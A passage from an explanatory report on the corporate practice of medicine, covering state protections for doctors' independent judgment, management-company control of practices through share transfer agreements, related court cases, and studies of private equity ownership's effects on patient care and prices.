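The review process did not protect his job while the dispute continued. He alleged the hospital refused his request for a review before it dismissed him in December 2011. His lawyer said the hospital later agreed to a hearing, scheduled for March 2013.

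### Texas: complaints inside the hospital

Texas has a narrower exception. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 894*, passed in 2011, covers small rural hospitals with a federal "critical access" designation, hospitals that are the sole provider for their community, and hospitals in counties of 50,000 people or fewer.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Hospital Duties and Policies*, these hospitals must appoint a chief medical officer recommended by the medical staff and approved by the governing board. They must also adopt and enforce policies that protect doctors' independent medical judgment. If the hospital provides malpractice insurance, the doctor keeps the right to consent to any settlement. Without that right, a hospital could settle a weak claim to save money, even if doing so hurt the doctor's reputation.

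In Texas, a doctor complains first through the hospital's own procedure, which must cover attempted as well as actual interference. This makes a complaint easier to start than in Illinois, because an attempt counts even if the doctor resists it and the patient isn't harmed. The Texas Medical Board explains that the hospital's chief medical officer must immediately report interference to the board. The weak point is that the officer has to report an employer that approved their appointment.

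Nonprofit health organizations in Texas have similar duties and face the same ban on disciplining doctors for patient advocacy. Since 2019 they have also needed an anti-retaliation policy. Under the Texas Legislature's *Anti-retaliation Policy* (2019), the medical board can act against an organization that fails to adopt or follow one. This gives the regulator the power over employers that critics said ordinary medical licensing lacked. Because complaints begin inside the hospital or with the board, counting lawsuits is a poor way to measure how often Texas doctors use these rules.

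### California: dismissal for advocacy

Section 2056 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it contrary to public policy to dismiss or penalise a doctor principally for advocating medically appropriate care. Advocacy can mean appealing an insurer's refusal to pay, or protesting a policy that the doctor reasonably believes makes good care harder to provide. The doctor has to show that the protest met the standards of reputable physicians and was the main reason for the punishment.

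A doctor who can prove this may sue for wrongful dismissal and seek damages, which the Illinois hospital statute does not offer. In *Khajavi v. Feather River Anesthesia Medical Group* (2000), a California appeals court let an anaesthetist pursue such a claim after an argument with a surgeon about whether to go ahead with an operation. The court held that the section was not limited to disputes over cost. Most doctors would probably find "principally" the hardest part to prove, because an employer can usually find another complaint about someone it wants to dismiss.

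Illinois has a comparable rule for health plans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Medically appropriate health care protection* forbids plans from retaliating against doctors who advocate for patients, and declares such advocacy to be state public policy.

### Self-governing medical staffs

The *Berlin* majority relied on the medical staff to keep managers out of clinical decisions. The staff consists of the doctors with privileges at the hospital, whether or not it employs them. The Illinois Administrative Code requires the staff to meet regularly, keep minutes and review clinical work. The staff's bylaws cover matters such as how the hospital may withdraw a doctor's privileges.

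Doctors have had limited success in enforcing those bylaws against a hospital. In one Illinois case, doctors sued after their hospital required them to carry more malpractice insurance without getting the medical staff's approval. Some were struggling to pay the premiums. American Medical News (2006) described it as the first Illinois case to test whether bylaws are a binding contract outside disputes over privileges. The ruling disappointed the doctors, and an editorial in American Medical News (2006) complained that the court seemed willing to enforce bylaws only when a doctor's clinical competence was in question.

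A doctor who loses privileges can ask for a hearing and can sue if the hospital ignores its own procedures. Damages are harder to get, because Illinois law gives hospitals broad immunity for peer review. Justia's *Valfer v. Evanston NW Healthcare* summarizes a 2016 Illinois Supreme Court case in which a gynaecologist sued after a review of 21 of his cases ended his privileges. The trial court found that the hospital was immune and had followed its bylaws, and he lost his appeal. The law firm Hall Render describes an earlier appeal in which the judges limited the exception to this immunity to actual or deliberate harm to the doctor's physical safety, not damage to his professional reputation. The immunity has limits, though. In the Illinois State Bar Association's *Muhammad v. Riverside Healthcare* (2026), an appeals court reversed a finding that the defendants were immune.

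Hospitals sometimes need the power to overrule a doctor. In *Lo v. Provena Covenant Medical Center*, an Illinois Appellate Court case, the hospital said outside reviewers had found problems in a surgeon's open-heart operations. The surgeon intended to continue without the supervision the hospital demanded, so the hospital suspended his privilege to perform open-heart surgery. The court accepted that a hospital could do this on its own initiative. Patients would have had less protection if the surgeon's judgment had been final.

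The bigger weakness is that many members of the medical staff now work for the hospital. The *Berlin* majority described the medical staff as a separate professional body, but a salaried doctor depends on the hospital that the staff is supposed to check. Borchardt's hospital dismissed him even though he was president of its medical staff.

### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

These safeguards mostly concern patient care. Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, had no patients there. She also had no fixed-term contract, which made her an employee at will, and employers could traditionally dismiss such employees for any reason.

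In 1975 Dr. Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was disputed. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the whole team had at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. The rest of the team then decided to go ahead anyway, apparently after a directive from the marketing division.

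Pierce objected in a memo and told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project. After a meeting that she understood as a demotion, she resigned and sued. The court assumed in her favour that Ortho had ended her employment because of the dispute.

She lost, but the decision created a new protection for other employees in New Jersey. The court held that an employee can sue over a dismissal that violates "a clear mandate of public policy". That mandate can come from legislation, regulations or court decisions, and in some cases from a professional code of ethics. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not qualify. An employee who wins can recover damages, including punitive damages where appropriate.

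The majority required a clear mandate because they did not want courts to settle scientific disagreements inside companies. Pierce accepted that saccharin's safety was medically debatable and that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. Her lawyer did not plan to call experts to show that the formula was dangerous. The majority reasoned that if she could win on those facts, any researcher could challenge a project on grounds of individual conscience, and "chaos would result". With a specific rule, judges could decide whether the employer had asked someone to break it without deciding who was right about the drug. Employers would also know in advance which refusals they had to respect, and judges could dismiss weak lawsuits early.

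The oath's promise never to harm anyone was too general for this purpose, because it did not specifically forbid research without human tests. Ortho also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving the drug to patients, so the majority thought Pierce could not have harmed anyone by continuing to work on it. They wrote that the case would have been very different if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug anyway.

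Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought Pierce deserved a trial under it. He pointed to more specific standards, including the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research, the American Medical Association's guidelines for clinical investigation and the Nuremberg Code. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on any of them. That was harsh, since the court had only just announced what she needed to show. But under several of the standards he quoted, doctors should stop research when they judge it too dangerous, so applying them would have brought back the reliance on individual judgment that worried the majority.

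The clear-mandate test works well for an employee whose boss orders something a rule already forbids, but it gives little help to someone who thinks a product may be dangerous before regulators have decided what counts as dangerous. An AI engineer who refused to work on a model for that reason could lose for the same reason as Pierce. But if no agency had to approve the model before release, the engineer would have a stronger argument than Pierce on one point, because the majority relied heavily on the FDA's power to stop the drug from reaching patients.

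## How do investors control medical practices they may not own?

An investor who cannot own a clinic in California may still be able to control one through a management company. A doctor, known in the trade as a friendly physician, sets up a professional corporation, owns all its shares and employs the other doctors through it. The investor's management company runs the rest of the clinic under contracts that can give the investor de facto control, meaning actual power over the practice's decisions.

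The vast majority of states accept this structure, according to the law firm Sidley's client alert *Corporate Practice of Medicine Update* (2026). Their acceptance helps explain why *A Doctrine in Name Only* found no direct correlation between clear state bans and the extent of corporate ownership.

Companies that managed doctors' practices first spread in the 1990s, and many had collapsed by the end of the decade after expanding too fast. *The Corporate Backdoor to Medicine* (Rooke-Ley, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how such companies returned with money from private equity, insurers, retailers and drug wholesalers. Private equity deals to buy physician practices rose from 75 in 2012 to 484 in 2021, according to an analysis cited in the American Medical Association's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine*.

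The friendly physician often works for the management company. One Medical, which Amazon bought, and Oak Street Health, which CVS bought, each made a licensed executive of the management company an owner, director and officer of the practices. An executive licensed in many states can be the sole owner of all the company's practices there. Oregon's SB 951 targets these dual roles.

### The contracts

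The management agreement, often exclusive, covers staff, premises, equipment, billing and negotiations with insurers. Because the investor can't receive dividends from the practice, it has to take its profit through the management fee. *Tools to Challenge Big Medicine*, a guide from the campaign group American Economic Liberties Project, describes the management company as taking all the excess income in return for its services.

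A share transfer agreement requires the practice's owner to transfer the shares to a doctor the company selects if certain events occur. Mintz's *Continuing Activity in Application of California’s Corporate Practice of Medicine Prohibition* (2026), another law firm's alert, lists the usual triggers, which are the owner dying, becoming disabled, losing the medical licence or committing a felony. Many agreements are also triggered if the owner transfers shares without the company's approval or if the management agreement ends in certain circumstances.

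The last trigger matters most. In a brief to a state appeals court, the California Attorney General (2026) described contracts that let the company end its agreement with the owner at any time, after which the shares go to another doctor of the company's choice. On paper the company is a supplier, but it can replace the owner, and an owner who dismisses it loses the practice.

Other contract terms make it hard for owners to leave the arrangement. The management company may hold the lease and own the equipment, so a dentist who left could keep the shares but have nowhere to treat patients. California's 2026 settlement with Aspen Dental required the company to let departing owners take over their leases and buy their equipment at fair market value, Sidley reports. Friendly physicians also often have to sign noncompete and nondisclosure agreements, although California law generally voids noncompete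 clauses.

### An invented practice with $10 million in revenue

In this invented example, Dr Lee owns a California practice with ten doctors and fifteen-minute appointments. Patients and insurers pay the practice $10 million a year. The management company spends $4.5 million a year on nurses, receptionists, rent, equipment and billing, and charges the practice $5.7 million for them. It has also lent the practice $2 million at 10% interest.

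The company wants to cut appointments to twelve minutes so each doctor can see 25% more patients in the same hours. If every slot fills and the average payment per visit stays the same, revenue rises to $12.5 million. The doctors are on salary, and the company can reset its fee each year.

| | Fifteen-minute visits | Twelve-minute visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice revenue | $10.0 million | $12.5 million |
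| Doctors' pay, benefits and malpractice insurance | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Management fee | $5.7 million | $8.2 million |
| Interest on the company's loan | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Left in the practice | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Management company's own costs | $4.5 million | $5.0 million |
| Management company's surplus, including interest | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |

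The company earns another $2 million a year from the shorter visits, and the doctors earn nothing extra. The new fee is 64% above the cost of the services, which might attract a regulator's attention. A cautious company could charge a lower fee or collect part of the money as rent.

Dr Lee refuses to schedule twelve-minute visits because she thinks they are too short for elderly patients with several illnesses. The state medical board's guidance leaves that decision to a licensed physician, so the company can't impose the timetable itself. Instead, it ends the management agreement. That triggers the share transfer agreement, which requires Dr Lee to sell her shares for $100 to Dr Shaw, whom the company has chosen. Dr Shaw signs a new management agreement and approves twelve-minute visits, so a licensed physician has made the decision, as the guidance requires.

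Dismissing the company first wouldn't help Dr Lee, because that also triggers the transfer of her shares. Even if she kept them, the company could call in its $2 million loan, and the practice has only $100,000 to spare. Her best hope would be for the other doctors to threaten to leave with her, since the company can't bill for visits without them.

The company would probably never have to go this far, because Dr Lee knows about the transfer agreement and may accept the timetable to keep her practice. The Attorney General argues that such a clause divides the owner's loyalties even if the company never uses it. The Oregon Supreme Court made a similar argument in 1947 about an optometrist whom Standard Optical could dismiss at any time, but Dr Lee stands to lose a practice as well as a job.

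### Clinical decisions on paper

Under the usual contracts, the practice alone controls clinical care and the management company handles administration. California's medical board reserves clinical decisions for doctors, such as ordering tests, making referrals and choosing treatments. Unusually, it also reserves some business decisions that can give an outsider control of the practice, including setting coding and billing procedures, setting the terms of contracts with insurers, approving equipment, and hiring or firing based on clinical competence.

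A lawsuit against Envision Healthcare, a company that staffed hospital emergency departments, shows why a regulator might want such a long list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2022) describes the allegations, which Envision denied and no court ever tested. Envision allegedly decided how many doctors to hire and which ones, what to pay them, when they worked and how many patients they saw. It allegedly profited by paying doctors less, raising the number of patients per hour and using more physician assistants. A doctor on a thinly staffed night shift still chooses each patient's treatment, but has less time to take a history or check on someone who might be getting worse.

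Envision also allegedly issued treatment protocols and sent doctors reports comparing their performance with its standards. Protocols can improve care, and hospitals use them too. They are harder to ignore when the company that issues them also sets doctors' pay and can end their employment.

Coding means recording a patient's condition and the doctor's services in standard codes, which determine what the insurer pays. According to the complaint, Envision chose the codes and sent bills in the doctors' names without letting them see the bills. Rooke-Ley and colleagues cite press reports that Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, pushed doctors to see more patients and to record diagnoses that clinicians thought were wrong. A wrong diagnosis can stay in a patient's record and mislead the next doctor.

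Pay can influence treatment without anyone giving an order. A bonus for every visit above a target would shorten Dr Lee's appointments almost as reliably as a fixed schedule would. Mintz says Aspen Dental set clinicians' pay, chose which laboratories they could use and restricted how they communicated with patients. At the clinic company Carbon Health, the management company had complete authority over medical records, equipment, and hiring and firing clinicians. Both companies settled with California without admitting liability.

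Mintz calls this degree of control atypical and plainly unlawful. But a company that can replace the friendly physician who owns the practice doesn't need such explicit terms. It can send every reserved decision to that physician for approval, so the board's list protects patients only if the physician is free to refuse.

### The case for management companies

Medical practices need capital and management. Many of the pressures that led doctors to take hospital jobs, such as insurers' paperwork and low payment rates, also make a management company attractive. So do payment schemes under which a practice loses money if its patients need more care than expected. Retiring owners may get a generous price for their practices, and younger owners may get shares in the management company.

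Rooke-Ley and colleagues want tighter rules, but they acknowledge that some struggling practices must choose between a corporate management company and a hospital system. They add that telehealth companies rely heavily on the friendly physician model. The Mercatus Center argues that extending the doctrine to management discourages business models that might lower costs. *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger* (Hannon, 2026) goes further and calls the evidence linking these companies to higher costs weak. That dispute depends on studies of prices and care.

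Share transfer agreements also have a practical purpose. California prohibits the transfer of shares in a professional corporation to unlicensed people, so if Dr Lee died, her husband could not keep her shares unless he had a suitable licence. A company with millions invested in the practice would want to know who would own it next.

This is a good reason to plan for an owner's death or loss of licence, but not to let the company replace an owner who disagrees with it. The other doctors in the practice could choose the successor, and a lender can protect its money with a repayment schedule. Some investor-backed companies already operate with less control. Aledade and Pearl Health supply practices with technology and advice, and Rooke-Ley and colleagues describe their influence over how the practices run as more moderate. These companies may need less money than one that buys practices outright,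 so their example doesn't show that every investor would accept the same terms.

### What courts have decided

Epic Medical Management supplied a California doctor, Justin Paquette, with an office, equipment, staff, marketing and billing. According to Nelson Hardiman, Epic's monthly fee was 120% of its costs, subject to a 50% cap, and the parties later changed the formula. They took a dispute over the fees to arbitration, and Paquette then argued in court that the arrangement was illegal. Like Richard Berlin in Illinois, he was using a rule meant to protect patients in a dispute about his own contract.

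In their January 2016 decision, the appeals court judges did not rule directly on whether the arrangement was legal. They indicated that a percentage fee for full management services would not have violated the state's anti-kickback statute, according to Health Law Advisor's *Recent California Court Decision Provides Useful Guidance for Management Services Organizations*. That reassured management companies about their fees. But the Attorney General now relies on another passage, in which the judges wrote that the corporate practice question depends on whether the lay party "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control". A company with the right to replace Dr Lee could fail that test even if it never used that right.

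New York's highest court has been stricter in car insurance cases. Under the state's no-fault system, insurers pay for medical care after an accident regardless of who caused it. In *State Farm v. Mallela* (2005), the court allowed insurers to withhold payment from a medical corporation that wilfully and materially broke the licensing and incorporation laws, even without evidence of false bills. Insurers used the decision against practices that lay people secretly owned, according to Rivkin Radler's *Court Boosts Insurers in Fight Against Non-Physician-Owned Medical Providers* (2019).

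*Carothers v. Progressive* (2019) confirmed that insurers did not have to prove fraudulent intent. Ropes & Gray's *New York’s Highest Court Holds That Medical Practices That Cede Too Much* (2019) explains that a practice counts as "fraudulently incorporated" if it gives a management company too much operational and financial control. The ruling upheld a 2008 jury verdict that had eliminated about $20 million in claims against 54 insurers and self-insurers, according to *New York’s Highest Court Decides Carothers Case* (2019) by Rivkin Radler, which represented the insurers.

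Losing the right to payment is a severe penalty, and it also hurts the investor, whose management fee comes out of the practice's revenue. But the rule protects patients only indirectly. An insurer can refuse to pay even for a scan that a patient needed and a competent doctor performed. The decision also concerned only no-fault insurance.

The Envision suit could have produced a broader ruling. The plaintiff, the American Academy of Emergency Medicine Physician Group, competed with Envision in selling management services to doctors. It lost its business at Placentia Linda Hospital in August 2021, when the hospital gave the emergency contract to a medical group affiliated with Envision. That group's chief executive allegedly had no California medical licence, was a senior vice-president at Envision's Florida headquarters, and was an officer of more than a hundred affiliates.

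Envision argued that the case should fail because the plaintiff had not alleged that anyone but a licensed physician owned the group. In May 2022 the judge rejected this argument, because the plaintiff's theory was that Envision controlled the group regardless of who owned it. He let the case go ahead without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician group sues Envision Healthcare over corporate practice of medicine laws* reports that the plaintiff's lawyer said his client wasn't asking for money and would not accept payment to drop the case. Envision's bankruptcy halted the proceedings in May 2023. *Friendly PC Model Survives in California After Envision Healthcare Litigation Settlement* (Watkins, Saran and Ivey, 2024) reports that the company left California and reached a confidential settlement with the plaintiff, which dropped the suit on July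 23, 2024. The plaintiff got Envision out of the state, but other companies could keep using the same structure.

In a later California case, *Art Center Holdings v. WCE CA Art*, a Los Angeles trial judge found in April 2024 that the management company could "simply replace any doctor-owner at will" with one who would "bend to their will". The judge appointed a receiver, a neutral manager, to return the practice to its original owner.

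On appeal, the Attorney General asked the court to prohibit all such clauses. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, agreed that lay managers had improperly controlled a clinical aspect of this practice but urged the court to judge each arrangement on its facts. It warned that a general ban could deprive practices of capital and expertise. The appeal was still pending in July 2026.

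The Attorney General has the better argument when a company can replace a practice's owner for any reason. The association would judge each case on its facts, but that requires evidence of interference, and a doctor who gives in to avoid losing the practice leaves very little. The association's approach makes more sense for clauses that apply only when an owner dies or loses a licence.

### Why enforcement was rare

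For decades many regulators saw little reason to act. *A Doctrine in Name Only* explains that the doctrine came to look outdated as managed care grew, and that some states stopped enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission had also spent years attacking the medical profession's restrictions on corporate practice as anticompetitive.

Medical boards were poorly equipped for the work in any case. Envision wanted California's board to decide the dispute instead of the court. At the hearing, neither side could readily explain how a board investigation would start or what it would involve. The judge doubted that an agency that mainly disciplines doctors could handle detailed allegations about a multibillion-dollar company's structure and contracts. It was also unclear whether the board could order the remedies the plaintiff wanted.

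Regulators often don't know who controls a practice. Rooke-Ley and colleagues found that federal and state governments collect little data on ownership. Many acquisitions are too small to report to antitrust authorities, and state reviews of health care deals mostly cover mergers and acquisitions, so they can miss control gained through a contract. Investors may also be avoiding scrutiny by forming joint ventures with nonprofits, according to a campaign group's study described in *Private equity may skirt oversight with nonprofit healthcare joint ventures* (Halleman, 2026).

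The people who know the contract terms have reasons to keep quiet. Nondisclosure agreements bind many of the doctors. A friendly physician who reports the arrangement may be confessing to a violation, because the Attorney General considers the doctor to be aiding unlicensed practice. Patients never see the contracts. That leaves competitors, doctors in fee disputes and insurers to challenge the arrangements in court, and their lawsuits may end in a private settlement or be decided on another point of law.

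State attorneys general seldom used the doctrine against companies before 2025. One exception came about a decade earlier, when New York's attorney general settled with Aspen Dental for $450,000. Sidley reports that the terms restricted the company's discussions of clinical matters with staff and forbade it to impose clinical policies without a dentist's approval. Eleven years after the settlement, California accused the company of practising dentistry.

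## Does corporate ownership change care, and does the doctrine prevent it?

Because states rarely enforced the doctrine, researchers have had many investor-owned hospitals and practices to study. Most of their work is about whether care gets worse or more expensive under a new owner. Few researchers have tried to find out whether the doctrine prevents these harms, and evidence that the harms occur wouldn't show that it does.

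Researchers can't randomly assign owners to hospitals, so the better studies compare changes at hospitals that investors bought with changes over the same years at similar hospitals they didn't buy. This difference-in-differences design controls for permanent differences between hospitals and for national trends that affect all of them. It can't rule out that investors pick hospitals that were about to change anyway.

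### Complications and deaths in hospitals

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) applied this design to Medicare records from 2009 to 2019. It covered 662,095 stays at 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms and, for comparison, about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals. It counted complications that patients develop in hospital and that Medicare considers preventable, such as falls, infections and severe pressure ulcers.

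After a purchase, complications rose by 4.6 per 10,000 stays, or 25.4%, relative to the comparison hospitals. Falls rose by 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that do badly on these measures, so a new owner has no financial reason to overreport complications.

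At the purchased hospitals, the rate of surgical infections rose by 10.8 per 10,000 eligible stays, from 10.8 to 21.6. At the comparison hospitals, it fell by 4.9, from 17.5 to 12.6. The estimate is the difference between the two changes, which is 15.7, or 16.0 after adjusting for patients' characteristics. But few patients had the relevant operations, so the plausible range runs from a small fall to a rise of 34.

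Deaths in hospital, by contrast, fell by about 0.2 percentage points relative to the comparison hospitals, from a starting rate of 3.5%. That would be nearly 20 fewer deaths per 10,000 stays, which would matter far more than the extra complications. But by 30 days after discharge, there was no clear difference in deaths.

Kannan and colleagues suggest that the purchased hospitals were treating lower-risk patients and transferring more of the sick ones elsewhere. A patient who dies after a transfer doesn't count as a death at the first hospital. But transfers probably don't explain the whole drop. They rose by about 30 per 10,000 stays, and more than half of those extra patients would have had to die if they had stayed for transfers to account for all of it. Patients also went home or to other facilities sooner, and some may have died there. The 30-day death rate is a better measure because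 it includes deaths after patients leave, and it doesn't clearly show that the purchases raised or lowered deaths.

The same three researchers and two colleagues found a clearer effect in emergency departments. Their 2025 study in the Annals of Internal Medicine covered more than 1 million emergency visits at 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms and more than 6 million at 293 comparison hospitals. Miller's Harvard Medical School news article, *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, reports that deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits relative to the comparison hospitals, a 13% increase from the earlier rate of 52.

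The purchased hospitals also cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18% relative to the others. The researchers consider this the likely cause of the deaths, but the intensive care results make that less certain. Salary spending there fell by 16%, yet Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in mortality. The purchased hospitals were transferring more of their sicker patients, which may have hidden an effect.

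Both studies cover only patients in traditional Medicare, most of them elderly. Some other results favour private equity buyers. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found lower mortality among heart attack patients at hospitals acquired by private equity firms, though Kannan and colleagues point out that those patients may have been healthier to begin with.

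*Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* found that the heart attack death rate at German hospitals fell by 1.24 percentage points, from 12.82%, over the three years after an acquisition. The hospitals also became more likely to run a cardiac catheterization laboratory, where doctors can reopen blocked arteries, which shows how a buyer who invests in equipment might improve care. The study covered buyers of all kinds, so it isn't a test of private equity.

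New owners can also affect which patients a hospital treats. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 290 others. The purchased hospitals' share of births under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, fell by 12%.

### Nursing homes

The largest estimate of harm comes from nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.2 million Medicare patients who had short stays in for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 homes in that period. In the 2023 revision, deaths during the stay or within 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, at the homes these firms bought, based on a difference-in-differences comparison with other for-profit homes.

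That comparison may understate the harm, because the purchased homes began admitting healthier patients. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance from each patient's house to the nearest homes. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and how close they live to a private equity home should be unrelated to how sick they are. Patients who went to a private equity home because it was closer had an 11% higher risk of death. A further calculation gave a similar average increase for all Medicare patients in the study, though some of them benefited slightly.

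The 11% estimate, which is much higher than the 2% one, depends on the assumption about distance. Distance didn't correlate with the health risks that Gupta and colleagues could observe, but they couldn't test for risks missing from the records. The same caution applies to the total of 20,150 deaths over twelve years in an earlier version of the paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, which put the increase at 10%.

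After a private equity firm bought a home, nursing assistants, who help patients move, wash and eat, worked 3% fewer hours per patient per day. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and seem to have kept up care for their sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. Interest payments also more than tripled, since private equity firms often buy with borrowed money.

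*Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* compared long-term residents of homes with private equity investment to those of other for-profit homes. Before adjustment for other differences, emergency visits for conditions that good routine care can usually control rose by 13.1% in the private equity homes relative to the others, and hospital admissions for those conditions rose by 10.4%. Both groups of homes were run for profit, so the profit motive alone can't explain the gap.

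Gupta and colleagues cite two studies with milder findings. One found little evidence of declining quality at five Ohio chains. In the other, private equity increased the availability of nurses in homes that faced strong competition and reduced it in homes that didn't.

In both hospitals and nursing homes, the most likely cause of harm is a cut in staff. An owner can make that cut without overruling any doctor, and a doctor who is free to order close monitoring may find that nobody is available to do it. The doctrine doesn't set how many nurses a hospital must hire. An AI company could create a similar problem by leaving every safety judgment to its engineers while cutting the staff and time they have for testing.

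### Doctors' practices

Research on doctors' practices, where the doctrine applies most directly, is mostly about money. Singh, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices*, studied 578 practices in dermatology, gastroenterology and ophthalmology that private equity firms bought between 2016 and 2020. They compared private insurance claims from these practices with claims from 2,874 similar independent ones.

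Over the two years after a purchase, the average charge per claim rose by $71 (20.2%) relative to the independent practices. The amount insurers allowed, which is closer to the real price, rose by $23 (11.0%). The purchased practices also saw 25.8% more individual patients.

The share of established patients' visits that practices billed as longer than 30 minutes rose by 9.4%, although the patients' recorded health risks hadn't changed. Doctors may have spent more time with similar patients, or the practices may have billed more aggressively. Insurance claims record only what the practice billed, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

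The study also included only doctors who were at the same practice in 2016 and 2019, about 60% of the total. If the doctors who most disliked a new owner's demands had left, the results would not include them. Berquist, Klarnet and Dafny (2025), in *Sale of Private Equity–Owned Physician Practices and Physician Turnover*, found that when a private equity firm sold a practice, its doctors were 16.5 percentage points more likely than similar doctors to work elsewhere within two years.

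There is much less evidence on the quality of care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed research published between January 2021 and July 2025. It found no rigorous studies of how private equity investment in doctors' practices affects quality or access (*Health Care Consolidation*, 2025).

A later study, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026), followed 24,397 Medicare patients whose primary care practices had gone to private equity owners, and 121,939 similar patients, for 18 months. Preventable hospital admissions barely changed, with a plausible range from a 4% fall to a 5% rise, and emergency visits fell by 1.4%. These results make a large early increase in preventable admissions unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about harm that takes longer to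 appear or doesn't put patients in hospital.

Hannon, who opposes California's new restrictions on investors, calls the evidence that private equity and management companies raise prices "thin, at high risk of bias, and still emerging". "Thin" is a fair description, and the GAO also called the research limited. But the GAO did find some evidence of higher prices for private insurers, and the 11% rise that Singh and colleagues measured is hard to dismiss.

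Hannon blames hospital consolidation instead, and notes that prices at California's largest hospital systems rose 113% in a decade, compared with 70% at other hospitals. The difference is a good reason to worry about large hospital systems, but it isn't evidence that investors are harmless.

### Hospital employment, referrals and imaging

Hospital ownership of practices has a clearer effect on prices than on quality. *Physician practice consolidation skyrocketing* (Becker's ASC), which summarises the GAO review, reports that after hospitals and practices combined, office visits cost about 17% more and doctors' prices for childbirth rose by about 15%.

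*Impact of Hospital-Physician Integration on Medicare Patient Mix* (2025) examined Medicare records from 2014 to 2019 and found no evidence that hospital employment led doctors to treat sicker patients, a change that might justify higher prices.

The GAO concluded that quality generally stayed the same. Berkeley Research Group's *California's Ban on Physician Employment by Hospitals* (2022) describes two studies that agree. The California Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from repealing the ban, hosts the report on its website. In one of the studies, Scott and colleagues compared 803 hospitals that began employing doctors with 2,085 that didn't, and found no associated change in deaths, readmissions, length of stay or patient satisfaction. In the other, Short and Ho compared 4,438 hospitals on 29 quality measures. Those that employed doctors did about as well as the others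 on 27 and better on two.

These results count against the early courts' assumption that a salary from a lay employer endangers patients. But they are averages for whole hospitals, and an employer might influence individual decisions without changing a hospital's death rate.

A hospital that employs a doctor can earn money from the tests and specialist visits the doctor orders, so referrals and scans are the obvious decisions to check. According to Becker's ASC, the GAO review includes evidence that Medicare spent an extra $40 million on imaging and $33 million on laboratory work from 2013 to 2016 because these services moved into hospital outpatient departments. The extra spending is a small part of Medicare's budget, and it shows only that tests moved to a more expensive place, not that doctors ordered unnecessary ones.

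*How Government Policy Is Consolidating the Practice of Medicine* (Winegarden, 2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, argues that hospitals may strongly encourage or even require their doctors to refer patients within the same system. Berkeley Research Group reports that when Colorado let a wide range of health facilities employ doctors in 2016, it prohibited them from requiring exclusive in-house referrals. It also banned financial incentives to increase services artificially.

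### What doctors report about their autonomy

Claims data can't show that a doctor ordered an in-house scan to avoid an argument with a manager. A survey might, but doctors' groups have a stake in the answers. The Texas Medical Association's *Study* carries a headline stating that non-physician ownership of practices hurts the quality of care. The association was campaigning to repeal a federal ban on new physician-owned hospitals, and had made protections against corporate practice a priority in the Texas legislature. Doctors' opinions of their employers are useful evidence of pressure at work, but don't show that patients did worse.

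Progressive Policy Institute's *Fixing a Broken System* (2025) reviews 70 economic studies and concludes that hospital purchases of medical practices raise prices and erode doctors' autonomy. The evidence on prices is much firmer than the evidence on autonomy. *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027* still lists the effect of ownership on clinical decisions and doctors' autonomy among the questions that need research. This gap is serious for defenders of the doctrine, who want it to protect independent judgment.

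### Do states with a strict doctrine do better?

No published study appears to compare how patients fare in states with strict and lenient versions of the doctrine. Berkeley Research Group accurately writes that it found no evidence of better quality in states with bans, but hardly any evidence exists on the question. Its own analysis compared hospital-owned groups of Medicare providers with other groups, rather than comparing states, and found nearly identical quality scores.

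Congress wanted to know whether bans on hospitals employing physicians made emergency care harder to provide. HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Prohibitions on Hospital Employment of Physicians* (1991) identified five states with clear bans (California, Colorado, Iowa, Ohio and Texas) and used survey answers from administrators at 115 hospitals there. Of those administrators, 41% said the ban made it harder to staff medical services, and 24% said the same of basic emergency care. The study asked about some of the doctrine's drawbacks but didn't look for benefits to patients.

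A third of the administrators didn't know their state had a ban. Their lawyers may have written the hospital's contracts to comply with it, but a rule managers have never heard of is unlikely to keep them from pressuring a doctor. A researcher who sorted states only by their written law would count all these hospitals as subject to a strict doctrine.

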